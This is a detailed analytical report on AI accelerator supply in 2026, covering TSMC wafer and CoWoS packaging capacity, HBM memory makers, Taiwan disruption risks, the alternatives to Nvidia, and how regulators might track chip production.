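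TSMC's customers face other shortages besides wafers. Wei said in July that packaging capacity was tight enough to limit his customers' growth. In November, Kevin Zhang, a senior TSMC executive, said customers were also short of electricity and substrates, the boards beneath the packaged chips (聯合新聞網's *台積電喊先進製程需求「永無止境」 AI成長呈現拋物線攀升* (2026)).

The buyer of 100,000 B200s negotiates with Nvidia, not TSMC. Nvidia already has an allocation from TSMC and has probably promised most of it to other customers. Unless TSMC gives Nvidia more wafers, a new order of this size mainly changes who gets GPUs and when. Likewise, if a government blocks the order, Nvidia can sell the chips to the next customer in line.

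Buying this chip is further complicated because TSMC is converting some of its 5nm equipment to make 3nm wafers, which newer products need. The 5nm family's share of wafer revenue fell from 33 percent to 28 percent between the second and third quarters of 2026. Total revenue grew so quickly that 5nm revenue stayed roughly the same, so output may not have fallen yet, but TSMC is directing its growth to other processes.

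### Why TSMC doesn't build faster

TSMC has to pay for a fab years before it can sell wafers from it. When an analyst asked in January whether AI demand was real, Wei said he was "also very nervous about it" and that spending more than $50 billion carelessly would be a "big disaster" for TSMC. He had spent three or four months talking to the cloud providers and asking for evidence that AI was helping their businesses. He had also checked their finances and concluded that they were very rich.

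A finished fab costs nearly the same whether it is busy or idle. TSMC generally spreads the cost of its equipment over five years. If $50 billion of its 2026 spending went to equipment, that would add about $10 billion a year to its costs, even if customers canceled their orders. TSMC had a mild version of this problem after the pandemic, when demand for electronics fell and its gross margin dropped from 59.6 percent in 2022 to 54.4 percent in 2023.

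But TSMC could easily absorb one bad year of investment, having earned $23.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026. The danger is several years of spending at this level followed by a sudden stop, and about five customers now account for a larger share of its business than ever. Wong warned in October that a slowdown by the biggest buyers would quickly hurt chipmakers, and said one possible cause was AI labs developing new models more slowly. Calls for labs to do so were already growing. A government that wants AI companies to slow down should expect this to affect TSMC's building plans, and TSMC has a reason to build less if it takes these calls seriously.

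TSMC also risks less by building too little than by building too much. If it builds too little, customers that can't leave for three to five years will wait, and TSMC will sell everything it makes at a gross margin of about 66 percent. If it builds too much, it pays for the empty fabs. TSMC therefore has a reason to keep capacity somewhat below demand, up to the point where customers start preparing to use Samsung or Intel. It seems to think that point is getting closer. Wei said in October that he had no intention of leaving business to others, and that TSMC had nearly 25 construction projects under way worldwide.

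### Other places to make the wafers

| Plant | Process | Volume production | Known volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC Arizona, first fab | 4nm | Since late 2024 | About 10,000 wafers a month in early 2025; 30,000 planned |
| TSMC Arizona, second fab | 3nm | Third quarter of 2027 | Not published |
| TSMC Arizona, third fab | 2nm | 2029 | Not published |
| TSMC Kumamoto, Japan, second fab | 3nm | 2028 | Not published |
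| Samsung, Taylor, Texas | Advanced | Producing Tesla's AI5 in 2026 | Not published |
| Intel | 2nm class | Yes, mostly its own chips | Not published |
| Terafab, Texas | Intel's 14A (planned) | Second half of 2028 (target) | 100,000 wafers a month at first (target) |

TSMC's first Arizona fab is the only plant outside Taiwan in this table that could make the order now. Its 4nm process belongs to the same family as the B200's, and it has made Blackwell dies since October 2025. At its planned 30,000 wafers a month, it could make the whole order in about a week if it made nothing else. But Apple expects more than 100 million chips from the site in 2026. If each chip is about 100 mm², they would take roughly 14,500 wafers a month, nearly half of the planned output, and AMD is also a customer.

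Even at 30,000 wafers a month, the fab's output would equal only about 16 percent of the 5nm-family wafers that TSMC shipped in late 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate. The dies would also have to go to Asia for packaging.

Cost is only a small obstacle to making GPUs in Arizona. TSMC's founder, Morris Chang, said in 2022 that chips made there might cost at least 50 percent more to make than chips from Taiwan. A 50 percent increase would add about $450 to the cost of a B200, a little over 1 percent of its sale price.

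TSMC has pledged $265 billion to Arizona for ten fabs and two packaging plants. President Trump gave the total as $365 billion at the December ceremony, but the company corrected the figure (Focal News' *TSMC Breaks Ground on Fifth Phoenix Fab* (2026)). At an earlier stage of the plan, TSMC expected Arizona to hold about 30 percent of its capacity at 2nm and below. It hasn't published a schedule for the latest $100 billion, and Wei said the timing would depend on the market. US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said American factories make less than 2 percent of the cutting-edge chips the country uses. He said this share would rise to 40 and then 50 percent, but didn't say when.

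As of October, TSMC plans to produce 3nm chips in Japan in 2028, although Maruccia reported early in the year that it was converting a plant there to 2nm and would open it in 2027. TSMC is also adding 3nm fabs in Tainan, Taiwan, due to start production in the first half of 2027 and the first half of 2028. These fabs will be ready sooner than most of the overseas capacity, so the shortage is keeping TSMC's production in Taiwan.

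Samsung is the most experienced alternative. Its foundry sales grew by 1.8 percent in the second quarter of 2026, while TSMC's grew by 12 percent, and some of Samsung's growth came from the base layers of HBM stacks instead of processors. Samsung did win an important AI design from Tesla, but that chip goes into cars and robots, where a die can be much smaller than a B200's.

Intel also makes chips in the 2nm class, and Wei calls it a "formidable competitor." It still produces mostly for itself, and it is one of TSMC's ten largest customers. By Wei's lower estimate, an outside designer that chose Intel in 2026 would be unlikely to get large volumes before 2029.

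Terafab is the most ambitious plan and the least certain. Tesla and SpaceX want to make processors and memory and package them at one site in Texas, with Intel's help. Observer's *Chipmaking Titan C.C. Wei Eyes Texas as TSMC’s A.I. Demand Surges* (2026) reports that Elon Musk is aiming for a test chip in May or June 2027 and volume production in the second half of 2028, and has admitted that the dates are very uncertain. The first phase has a budget of about $16.8 billion, less than Varas and colleagues' 2021 estimate for one state-of-the-art fab. That money is supposed to start a plant that would make more than three times as many wafers as TSMC plans for its first Arizona fab.

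SpaceX told investors in May 2026 that Terafab was at a very early stage and that neither Tesla nor Intel had to stay in the project. TSMC has discussed using Terafab's capacity, but Wei insists that TSMC would have to run any shared factory, and Musk wants Terafab to run its own. Terafab's chips are meant for Tesla's robots and cars and for SpaceX's satellites, so even if it succeeds, it would help buyers of Nvidia GPUs only if Musk's companies stopped competing for TSMC's wafers.

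### What a disruption in Taiwan would do

TSMC's 5nm family ships about 44,000 wafers a week by Epoch AI's estimate, enough for seven orders of this size. TSMC would lose at least that many wafers in a week's stoppage. It could lose far more, because an advanced wafer spends 14 to 20 weeks in the fab, so between 620,000 and 890,000 are unfinished at any time. A power failure or an earthquake can ruin some of these, depending on which step they have reached. If TSMC lost them all, it would have no finished wafers for three to five months after restarting.

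TSMC has dealt well with earthquakes so far. After a magnitude 7.2 earthquake off Taiwan's east coast in April 2024, the company had more than 70 percent of its equipment running again within ten hours and put its losses at about NT$3 billion ($92 million). An earthquake near its Tainan fabs in January 2025 cost it NT$5.3 billion (around $160 million), or about half a day's revenue. Neither earthquake struck directly beneath the main cluster of fabs in Hsinchu, so they are weak evidence about the worst case.

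Electricity is a more serious weakness. When Wei was asked in January about power for data centers, he said he worried first about electricity in Taiwan. The island imports nearly all its fuel. It generates more than 40 percent of its electricity from liquefied natural gas and keeps less than two weeks' supply of the gas. In a blockade, TSMC might still fly its chips out, since they are small and valuable, but it would soon be competing with homes and hospitals for power.

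Taiwan also imports helium, which fabs use to cool wafers and find leaks. Qatar, one of the largest producers, ships it through the Strait of Hormuz. Financial Express reports that TSMC began monitoring its helium supply in March 2026 because of the disruption there. The disruption has also affected other chipmaking chemicals. TSMC kept setting sales records through the third quarter, so it evidently coped, but it would have fewer options if ships couldn't reach Taiwan at all. Observer reports that TSMC is also looking for equipment with fewer rare-earth parts in case China restricts exports.

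Published estimates of the damage differ mostly because they count different things:

- Varas and colleagues assumed in 2021 that Taiwan's foundries would stop for a year. They estimated that makers of electronic devices would lose about $490 billion in revenue. They left out the effects on the rest of the economy.
- A US government analysis put the cost of a Chinese blockade at up to $2.5 trillion a year for the world economy. This was before any sanctions or military response.
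- Bloomberg projected a cost of $5 trillion for a blockade, including trade barriers and turmoil in financial markets as well as missing chips.

All three date from before most of the growth in AI spending, so their figures for lost chip sales are probably too low now. None of them estimates how likely a blockade is. Some people in Taiwan's government argue that the fabs act as a "silicon shield", making a blockade less likely because China needs the chips too and other countries would defend the supply. Matthew Pottinger, a former US deputy national security adviser, disagrees, arguing that China's leaders may not weigh costs the way people in democracies expect. If the shield works, the Arizona fabs weaken it somewhat by giving the United States less to lose.

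In a short disruption, a buyer of B200s would depend on Nvidia's stock of finished chips, which every other customer would want too. In a long one, the Arizona fab would be the only plant still making the dies, and the US government would probably influence who got them.

Varas and colleagues estimated that permanently replacing Taiwan's foundries would take at least three years and $350 billion. That sum no longer looks extraordinary, since TSMC alone may spend more than half of it in three years. But three years looks optimistic, because TSMC took longer than that to go from breaking ground in Arizona to volume production at a single fab, even with engineers from Taiwan and a manufacturing process that already worked.

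## Packaging and memory: the limits after the wafer is made

A B200 die can't run anything when it leaves the fab, whether the fab is in Taiwan or Arizona, because it has no memory beside it and can't plug into a server. Each of the B200's eight memory stacks exchanges data with the processor over 1,024 separate connections, so the chip needs 8,192 for data alone. Advanced packaging connects the contacts on the underside of the die, which are a few hundredths of a millimeter apart, to those on a circuit board, which can be a millimeter apart.

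### How CoWoS works

The name stands for "chip on wafer on substrate", which is also the order of assembly:

1. TSMC makes an interposer, a thin layer of very fine wiring that will sit under all the dies. In the original version this is a single piece of silicon, with copper-filled holes that carry power and signals down through it. The B200 needs a larger base than that version allows, so TSMC sets small silicon bridges into a layer of resin instead.
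2. TSMC tests the processor dies, cuts them from their wafer and places the good ones on the interposer wafer, along with the memory stacks. Microscopic solder bumps join the parts.
3. It fills the gaps with resin, grinds down the back of the wafer to expose the vertical connections, and cuts the wafer into separate modules.
4. Each module goes onto a substrate, a small multilayer board that spreads the connections out to a spacing that a server's circuit board can handle. A metal lid on top carries away heat.
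5. TSMC or a specialist testing company runs the finished package to find faults.

By the last step, each package contains about $900 of processor dies and $2,900 of memory, so a late failure is expensive. TSMC says more than 98 percent of its largest current packages work, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's details next-gen CoWoS roadmap* (2026). That is well above Epoch AI's estimate of 65 to 95 percent for the B200, possibly because TSMC counts only failures in its own assembly steps. If 98 percent of B200s passed, TSMC would need to start about 102,000 packages for the order instead of 125,000, and would use 184,000 fewer memory stacks.

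### Why larger packages slow production

A lithography machine can print an area of at most 26 by 33 mm, or 858 mm², in one exposure. The industry calls this area a reticle and measures packages in multiples of it. The B200's base covers about three reticles. TSMC is already producing packages of 5.5 reticles and plans to reach 9.5 in 2027 and 14 in 2028. Fewer of these fit on each round wafer:

| Package base | Area | Packages per wafer |
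|---|---|---|
| B200 | about 2,500 mm² | about 15 |
| 5.5 reticles | about 4,700 mm² | about 9 |
| 9.5 reticles | about 8,200 mm² | 4 or 5 |
| 14 reticles | about 12,000 mm² | 2 or 3 |

The last three counts assume square bases with no gaps between them. Wafers per month can be a misleading measure of progress because larger packages mean fewer per wafer. If TSMC doubled its CoWoS capacity while its customers moved from B200-size packages to 5.5-reticle ones, it would finish only about 20 percent more packages, although each would hold more computing power.

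Large packages are also harder to assemble. Silicon, resin and substrate expand by different amounts when heated, so a larger package bends more. It also has more joints that can fail. A 9.5-reticle package needs a substrate of 120 by 150 mm, about the size of a postcard.

Blackwell chips also reportedly take three to four times as long to test as chips from Hopper, the generation that includes the H100, and Rubin chips could take up to seven times as long (Tom's Hardware). Machines that tested 100,000 Hopper chips in a month would test only 25,000 to 33,000 Blackwell chips in the same time.

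TSMC plans to address the shape problem by replacing round wafers with rectangular panels, which waste less space at the edges. It aims to start pilot production of this method, called CoPoS, in mid-2027, too late to help anyone buying B200s. TrendForce's *TSMC CoWoS Supply-Demand Gap Reportedly Seen Narrowing from 20% to 10%* (2026) gives 2028 to 2029 for mass production, with Nvidia's Feynman generation the first to use it.

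### A shortage that was supposed to end in 2025

In September 2023, Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, said that the company was short of CoWoS capacity, not of AI chips. Tom's Hardware reported that demand had tripled in a year and that TSMC could meet about 80 percent of it. Liu expected the shortage to ease in about 18 months, around the spring of 2025.

TSMC expanded quickly, but demand grew about as fast. In May 2026 the company forecast that CoWoS capacity would grow by more than 80 percent a year between 2022 and 2027 (TrendForce), or roughly 19-fold over the five years. In June 2026, institutional investors still put the shortfall at around 20 percent, the same as Liu had described, and expected it to fall to 10 percent by the end of the year. A month later, Wei still described capacity as "extremely tight" (Wang, 2026, *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners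 ramp expansion*).

### How much CoWoS capacity there is

TSMC doesn't publish its monthly packaging capacity, so figures come from analysts, investors and unnamed people in the supply chain. They differ even for the current year. Tom's Hardware cites industry estimates, collected by TrendForce, of just over 106,000 wafers a month in 2026 and a target of 227,000 in 2027. The Taiwanese newspaper China Times gives more than 130,000 for 2026 and 200,000 for 2027, according to Asianet Newsable (2026). *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (Chen, 2026) reported market talk in July of 200,000 or more for 2027.

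Other forecasts come from Galen Zeng of the market research company IDC (Zeng 2026), from a broker quoted in UDN's *TPU、AWS 需求強勁 法人上修台積電 CoWoS 產能預估*, and from Taiwanese press reports summarized by TecnoAndroid (2026).

| Estimate | 2026 | 2027 | End of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDC, March 2026 | 125,000 | | |
| Investors cited by TrendForce, June 2026 | 120,000–140,000 | | |
| Broker cited by UDN | | 180,000 (year-end) | 220,000 |
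| Press reports cited by TecnoAndroid | 130,000 (year-end) | | 260,000 |
| China Times, October 2026 | over 130,000 | 200,000 | |
| Industry estimates cited by Tom's Hardware, October 2026 | over 106,000 | 227,000 | |

Timing may explain some of the gap for 2026. If capacity rose from 80,000 wafers a month in January to 130,000 in December, it would average 105,000, so both figures could be right. For 2027, TrendForce expects TSMC to expand by more than 60 percent, which would bring 130,000 to at least 208,000, so 200,000 or slightly more looks like the safest estimate. All of these forecasts could still be too low. In June 2025, DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese trade publication, projected only 88,000 wafers a month for the end of 2026.

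The order for 100,000 B200s needs about 8,300 CoWoS wafers. That is 2.3 days of output at 106,000 wafers a month, 1.9 days at 130,000, and would be little more than one day at the capacity forecast for 2027. The disagreement over capacity therefore hardly affects a single buyer, but it matters to anyone estimating how many accelerators the world can make. The two October forecasts for 2027 differ by 27,000 wafers a month, which would be enough for more than 300,000 finished B200s every month, or three orders of this size.

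### Machines and prices

TSMC has set aside 10 to 20 percent of its 2026 capital budget, or $6 billion to $12.8 billion, for advanced packaging, testing, masks and a few other items, so money is not the main obstacle. In July TSMC told investors that it foresaw no bottlenecks in its expansion because it plans with its equipment suppliers well in advance. But Chen reported the same month that packaging equipment took at least seven to nine months to arrive and that suppliers were still waiting for TSMC to divide up its orders.

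By October, lead times for packaging equipment had reportedly stretched from three to six months to as long as eight. TSMC had stopped bargaining for discounts on that year's equipment, apparently because getting the machines on time mattered more. Cliff Hou, one of its senior executives, said the company's expected equipment needs in July were 1.9 times its original estimate. A packaging machine ordered in December 2026 might not arrive until the following August, and TSMC would still have to install it. Adding packaging machines is still much faster than building a wafer fab, so TSMC can fix a packaging shortage sooner than a wafer shortage.

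TSMC is also reportedly considering raising CoWoS prices by 10 to 20 percent. Packaging costs Nvidia about $1,100 per B200, so a 20 percent increase would add $220 per chip, or $22 million to the order. That is less than 1 percent of the sale price and won't make Nvidia order fewer packages. Higher prices might persuade companies with cheaper chips to package them elsewhere, which would leave more CoWoS capacity for accelerators.

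### Who else can package an accelerator

Packaging companies are the nearest source of relief. The investors cited by TrendForce expected TSMC's outside partners to add 50,000 to 60,000 wafers a month of capacity in 2026, bringing the industry total to almost 200,000. That would give TSMC 67 to 74 percent of the total, far below the 90 percent in Akimitsu's table, and lower the market's concentration score from 8,100 to roughly 5,000 to 6,000. However, some of the partners' capacity may cover only the later steps of packages that TSMC has begun, so it couldn't replace TSMC's.

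ASE, the largest of these companies, mostly helps indirectly, because the CPUs it packages leave space at TSMC for GPUs. The broker cited by UDN expects ASE's own advanced packaging capacity to reach 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2027, up from an earlier forecast of 30,000. ASE's three main projects are Nvidia's Vera CPU, AMD's Venice CPU and a set of Broadcom network chips. Amkor is also getting more business from customers that can't find room at TSMC.

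Intel offers an alternative, EMIB-T, which mounts the processors and memory on a substrate with small silicon bridges embedded in it, instead of placing an interposer under the whole package. Taiwanese analysts put its capacity at the equivalent of 15,000 to 20,000 CoWoS wafers a month in 2027 and 40,000 to 45,000 in 2028, according to TecnoAndroid. That would be at most a tenth of TSMC's capacity in 2027 and about a fifth in 2028. The technology suits the custom chips that Google and Amazon design. Nvidia designed the B200 for CoWoS and would have to redesign and requalify the package before Intel could assemble it.

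Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, said in July that EMIB-T was meeting its targets for yield and reliability. Asked in October whether TSMC would help customers who had chosen Intel and then couldn't get enough packages, Wei said he was trying not to answer directly, "but let me say that, yes, we will be" (Asianet Newsable's *TSMC CEO Hints Company Could Back Up Customers*). Helping them would also benefit TSMC, which may have made the dies and can't sell more of them if nobody can package them.

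The United States will get little help with packaging before 2028. TSMC can make advanced dies in Arizona, but as of September 2026 all of its own packaging capacity was in Taiwan, so it has been flying the wafers there. The flight costs relatively little, since a wafer weighs about 130 grams and the 6,400 processor wafers for this order would weigh a little over 800 kilograms. But the trip adds time, and it undermines one of the main reasons for the Arizona fab. During a blockade of Taiwan, the fab could keep making B200 dies, but TSMC couldn't turn them into GPUs at its own plants.

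TSMC planned to begin work on the first of its two Arizona packaging plants in 2026. It is also working with a partner that is already building there (RoadShowing), presumably Amkor, which has a site near Phoenix. GlobalFoundries, an American foundry, has agreed to make silicon interposers for CoWoS in the United States under a five-year, $2 billion contract, and expects to increase production in the first half of 2028. An interposer is only the base of the package, so this contract will help only if someone has the equipment for the remaining steps.

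### How memory makers build a stack

A stack of high-bandwidth memory goes through its own packaging process before it reaches TSMC. The maker produces wafers of DRAM, the memory that computers use for the data they are working on. It etches thousands of holes through each die, fills them with copper and grinds the wafer until it is thinner than a human hair. It then stacks the dies on a base die that handles communication with the processor.

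The B200's stacks have eight layers of memory each, so the finished order contains 6.4 million DRAM dies. Newer stacks often have 12. A single bad layer can ruin the stack, and the risk grows with height:

stack yield ≈ (yield per layer)ⁿ

Here n is the number of layers. If each layer succeeded 99 percent of the time, 92 percent of eight-layer stacks and 89 percent of 12-layer stacks would work. At 97 percent per layer, the figures would be 78 and 69 percent. Memory makers don't publish their real rates.

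HBM4, the newest generation, adds another difficulty because its base die can require a logic-chip process. Samsung makes the base die in its own 4nm fab, according to *삼성전자, 2Q HBM 점유율 21%→33% '껑충'* (박, 2026). SK Hynix gets its base dies from TSMC, so memory supply also depends partly on TSMC's wafers.

### The three makers

SK Hynix had 50 percent of HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung had 33 percent and Micron had 18 percent, according to Counterpoint Research figures reported in The Tribune's *Samsung narrows SK hynix HBM lead as HBM4 shipments accelerate*. The shares add up to 101 because of rounding. A year earlier, SK Hynix had 64 percent and Samsung had 15 percent. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index is now about 3,900, slightly below the 4,174 in Akimitsu's table.

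Samsung may have since overtaken SK Hynix in HBM revenue; the investment bank Bernstein estimated that it did so in the third quarter (권 and 박 (2026), in *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청*). Samsung used a newer DRAM process for HBM4 than its competitors did, which was riskier but gave it a faster product.

A buyer of Nvidia GPUs depends on SK Hynix more than these shares suggest. JPMorgan expected the company to supply 54 percent of Nvidia's HBM in 2026, and Macquarie estimated that about 65 percent of SK Hynix's HBM went to Nvidia. Other accelerator designers are also bidding for HBM. KB Securities expects Nvidia to take only 35 percent of Samsung's HBM in 2027, with most of the rest going to companies such as Google, Amazon and AMD. *Nvidia's weakening AI chip dominance to benefit Samsung* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports all three estimates and cites a TrendForce forecast that Nvidia's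 share of world HBM demand would fall from 66 percent in 2025 to 58 percent in 2026.

CXMT, a Chinese company, may eventually join them as a fourth maker. It had 7 percent of the wider DRAM market in the second quarter of 2026, nearly twice its share a year before. Herald Business' *Micron closes in on SK hynix in DRAM market share* (2026) cites a Counterpoint analyst as saying that the important question was how aggressively CXMT would use money from its stock market listing to expand production of HBM and other newer memory. For now, it is growing mainly by selling ordinary DRAM in China.

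### What "sold out through 2029" means

In October 2026, SK hynix told investors that its DRAM and HBM were "effectively sold out" through 2029. That includes sales it is still negotiating as well as signed contracts, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *SK hynix says DRAM, HBM booked through 2029* (2026). The company has long-term agreements with 14 large customers, including cloud providers. These agreements cover more than half of its production capacity for 2027 and 2028 (SK hynix, 2026). They last up to five years, let prices move within an agreed range, and require deposits to discourage customers from backing out.

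A large buyer could still get high-bandwidth memory (HBM) for 2028, but would have to commit now. It is probably too late for 2027, because SK Hynix has already settled that year's HBM volumes and prices with its main customers. Nvidia arranges the memory supply for a buyer of 100,000 B200s, but a cloud provider that designs its own accelerators has to negotiate for itself.

SK Hynix also said that customers were asking for more than twice as much HBM as it could supply. As with TSMC's wafers, these requests probably overlap, so the real shortage is likely smaller. In October 2025 the company expected supply to stay tight through 2027 (The Asia Business Daily's *SK Hynix* (2025)), but a year later it moved that date to 2030. SK Hynix profits when customers believe this forecast and sign early, but their willingness to pay deposits years ahead suggests that they find it plausible.

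### Why memory output rises slowly

이 reports in *SK하이닉스, 'AI 고점론' 실적으로 깼다…2029년까지 메모리 '완판'* that existing memory plants are nearly full and a new one takes at least two years to build. HBM also uses roughly three times as much wafer area as ordinary DRAM for the same amount of memory, because the vertical connections need space and more dies fail. A company that moves a wafer from ordinary DRAM to HBM therefore makes less memory in total.

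Moving wafers to HBM isn't always profitable. In the second quarter of 2026, ordinary DRAM prices rose sharply while HBM prices were lower than a year earlier, partly because HBM4 was late and the older HBM3E was getting cheaper. Ordinary DRAM competes with HBM for wafers, and AI servers use a lot of it too, so an AI boom also raises its price.

Memory makers used to add capacity by shrinking their circuits to fit more memory on each wafer. SK Hynix says this is becoming harder, and that more investment and more fabs no longer increase supply proportionally (董 (2026), in *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会*). The company is also wary of overbuilding, because earlier booms ended in gluts and falling prices. It is putting up the shells of its new fabs ahead of schedule, but will install the equipment in stages as demand develops.

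Memory makers are adding some capacity. SK Hynix expected its M15X plant in South Korea to reach full output by the end of 2026 and plans to spend much more on expansion in 2027. Micron has moved up the first shipments from a new site in Taiwan from late 2027 to mid-2027, and its packaging plant in Singapore should add to its HBM output in the first half of 2027 (김, in *삼성 이어 마이크론도 “HBM4 매출 10억달러 돌파…생산 극대화 집중*).

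Chip designers can also equip more accelerators from the same supply of memory dies by using shorter stacks. Some of SK Hynix's customers are planning to switch from 12-layer to eight-layer stacks, and media reports name Nvidia as one of them. A supply of 96 DRAM dies makes eight 12-layer stacks or 12 eight-layer stacks, so the switch allows 50 percent more accelerators if each takes the same number of stacks. Each accelerator would have less memory, although the next generation of dies will hold more and make up for much of the loss.

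### Which input is the limit

An accelerator needs all of its parts, so the scarcest one determines how many companies can make:

maximum output = the smallest of (supply of each input ÷ amount needed per accelerator)

Epoch AI's figures for the last quarter of 2025 allow a rough estimate of how many B200 packages could have been started if every unit of each input had gone into B200s. The estimate does not subtract failures.

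| Input | Supply in the quarter | Needed per B200 | B200s it could support |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5nm-family wafers | 576,000 | 2 good dies, at 39 per wafer | about 11 million |
| CoWoS wafers | about 210,000 | 1/15 of a wafer | about 3 million |
| Memory stacks | about 33 million | 8 | about 4 million |

By these numbers, packaging limited B200 production, and memory was nearly as tight a constraint. Doubling TSMC's 5nm wafer output that quarter would not have produced any more B200s. A government that subsidizes a wafer fab to get more accelerators could run into the same limits.

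The table makes wafers look more plentiful than they were, because phones and ordinary processors use many of them, while nearly all HBM and most CoWoS capacity goes to AI chips. The table is also a year old, and Nvidia's newer products use 3nm wafers, which are scarcer. TSMC could make about 160,000 to 175,000 3nm wafers a month in the second quarter of 2026, and reports at the time described customers queuing for them (TrendForce).

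Stock levels and customers' behavior give more current evidence. Packaging is the limit if finished dies pile up waiting for assembly, whereas idle packaging lines mean that dies or memory are short. Designers also change their products to use less of whatever is hardest to get. In late 2026 they are cutting the height of memory stacks and asking Wei for more wafers. Investors expected the CoWoS shortfall to shrink to 10 percent by the end of the year, and in October TSMC promised enough packaging capacity to meet its customers' demand (Focus Taiwan). The broker cited by UDN expected a wafer shortfall of 15 to 20 percent in 2027. Memory is therefore probably the tightest input for new accelerators, followed by 3nm wafers and then packaging. The order of the first two is uncertain because SK Hynix reported its customers' requests, which may be inflated, while the broker estimated an actual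 shortfall.

Packaging and memory also give a regulator two ways to count accelerators. TSMC and its packaging partners know how many B200s they finish, and memory makers know how many stacks they deliver for them. Each B200 uses eight stacks. If the two counts differed by more than normal waste and inventory could explain, someone would have missed or hidden some production. Neither count shows who will end up with the chips.

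The B200 is less exposed to the newest shortages because it uses the 5nm family and HBM3E, but suppliers are moving away from both. TSMC is converting 5nm equipment to 3nm, and SK Hynix expected HBM4 to overtake HBM3E in volume and revenue in the fourth quarter of 2026. An order for 100,000 B200s made from scratch in 2027 would therefore need parts that suppliers have good reasons to stop producing.

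## Buying the chips or renting them from a cloud provider

A developer that wants the computing power of 100,000 B200s without waiting for them to be made can use another company's accelerators or rent B200s that a cloud provider has already installed. Both choices are common, and both change which companies know about the deal.

### Nvidia and its rivals

Nvidia's chips made up 62.5 percent of the AI computing power that the largest designers shipped between April and June 2026, according to Epoch AI estimates in Hindustan Times' *Nvidia’s rivals, from AMD to Google*.

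| Designer | Chips | Share of computing power shipped | How a developer gets them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | GPUs such as the B200 | 62.5% | Buys or rents |
| Google | TPU | 25.4% | Mostly rents from Google |
| Amazon | Trainium | 4.6% | Mostly rents from Amazon |
| AMD | Instinct GPUs | 4.1% | Buys or rents |
| Huawei | Ascend | 3.2% | Buys or rents, mostly in China |

These shares give a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of about 4,600, equivalent to a market of 2.2 equal-sized companies. Other estimates of Nvidia's share are much higher. Akimitsu's figures imply about 86 percent, and International Business Times' *10 Best AI Chip Makers in 2026* (2026) gives 80 to 85 percent.

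Price probably explains much of the difference. Nvidia took in $89 billion from data centers in the three months to July, more than five times what Broadcom took in from AI chips in the three months to August. But Nvidia shipped only about two and a half times as much computing power as Google, Broadcom's main partner. Google pays Broadcom for chips that Google largely designed, while Nvidia's prices include a gross margin of about 75 percent. Nvidia's share therefore looks bigger when measured by revenue than by computing power, and a regulator who cares about what the chips can do should use computing power.

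AMD sells the closest substitute for a B200. Its data center business had record revenue of $8.5 billion in the three months to September, up 97 percent from a year earlier, and its newest system links 72 GPUs, as Nvidia's racks do. The main obstacle to switching is software. Developers usually program Nvidia's chips through Nvidia's own platform, CUDA. AMD offers a program that translates some CUDA code, but it says its tools and Nvidia's "are not directly interchangeable". Anthropic has shown that a developer can work with several chip designers, since it leases TPUs and lists Trainium among the four kinds of chip it uses.

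Ironwood, Google's latest widely available TPU, can do about 2.3 times as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*. A B200 has almost the same speed, so the developer would need roughly 100,000 Ironwoods instead. Google connects them in pods of 9,216, so 11 pods would be enough.

Until recently the developer could only have rented those pods, but Google and Amazon have begun selling their chips to other companies too. Mint's *Nvidia’s trillion-dollar chip market has friends and foes closing in* quotes an investment analyst who was surprised by how fast this happened. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said in July that its chip operation would bring in more than $25 billion a year as a separate business.

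### The same factory behind most of them

Google decides how a TPU should work, and Broadcom helps turn the design into a chip that a foundry can make. Taiwan's MediaTek also works with Google, and smaller design companies such as Alchip do similar jobs for other customers. None of these partners has an advanced fab, so they too depend on TSMC. If TSMC makes every accelerator from the four American designers in the table, its chips provide nearly 97 percent of the computing power listed there.

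A developer that switches from B200s to TPUs therefore moves from Nvidia's part of TSMC's capacity to Google's, but still depends on the same three memory makers. Joe Saluzzi, a partner at the brokerage Themis Trading, has heard from data center companies that they can buy from Nvidia's rivals "as long as those companies can supply them." Epoch AI's *Methodology* for estimating chip ownership cites an industry analyst who believes that a shortage of TPUs forced Google itself to buy large numbers of Nvidia GPUs.

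A rule that applied only to Nvidia's sales would miss more than a third of new AI computing power. A rule applied to TSMC would cover nearly all of it, but TSMC doesn't know who will use the chips.

### What server makers do

Someone has to build a B200 or a TPU into a computer before it can do anything. To make an eight-GPU B200 server, a server maker starts with a board that holds the GPUs and the connections between them, then adds ordinary processors, more memory, storage, network cards, power supplies and cooling. It runs the server under a heavy load to find faulty parts before shipping it. For the 72-GPU version, the server maker fills a cabinet with trays of processors and network switches and installs the pipes for liquid cooling. Installers at the data center still have to connect the power, the cooling and thousands of cables.

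Server makers often buy GPUs from Nvidia and resell them inside finished machines. In Nvidia's terms, companies that buy from it are direct customers, and companies that get its products through them are indirect customers. Many AI developers and cloud providers are indirect customers. Nvidia records the sale when the direct customer receives the hardware, which may be weeks or months before the chips are running in a data center.

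In the quarter that ended in April 2026, three direct customers accounted for 54 percent of Nvidia's revenue. By the quarter that ended in October, the three largest accounted for 36 percent, according to Libnanews' *Nvidia* (2026). Nvidia doesn't name these customers, who may be server makers, cloud companies or both. The largest spent about $16 billion in three months. An order worth $3 billion to $4 billion would be a fifth to a quarter of that, so it could pass through a big server maker without looking unusual.

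Nvidia's public accounts are also a poor guide to where the chips go, because the company sorts revenue by where customers have their headquarters. Customers based in Taiwan, home to many server makers, spent $42.3 billion in the year to January 2026. Nvidia estimated in its *Segment Information* that 76 percent of data center revenue from these customers was for end customers in the United States and Europe. That leaves up to $10 billion for the rest of the world, enough for two or three orders of this size, which Nvidia does not break down by country.

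Nvidia must know more than it publishes, since it reports how much of its revenue comes from hyperscalers, including what they buy through other companies. But Nvidia's knowledge depends partly on what server makers tell it. In 2026 US prosecutors charged several Supermicro employees with shipping at least $500 million, and possibly as much as $2.5 billion, worth of Nvidia servers to China.

### Who owns the computing power

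Epoch AI estimates that five companies (Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. The table compares the largest owners with the order for 100,000 B200s, which have about as much computing power as 227,000 H100s.

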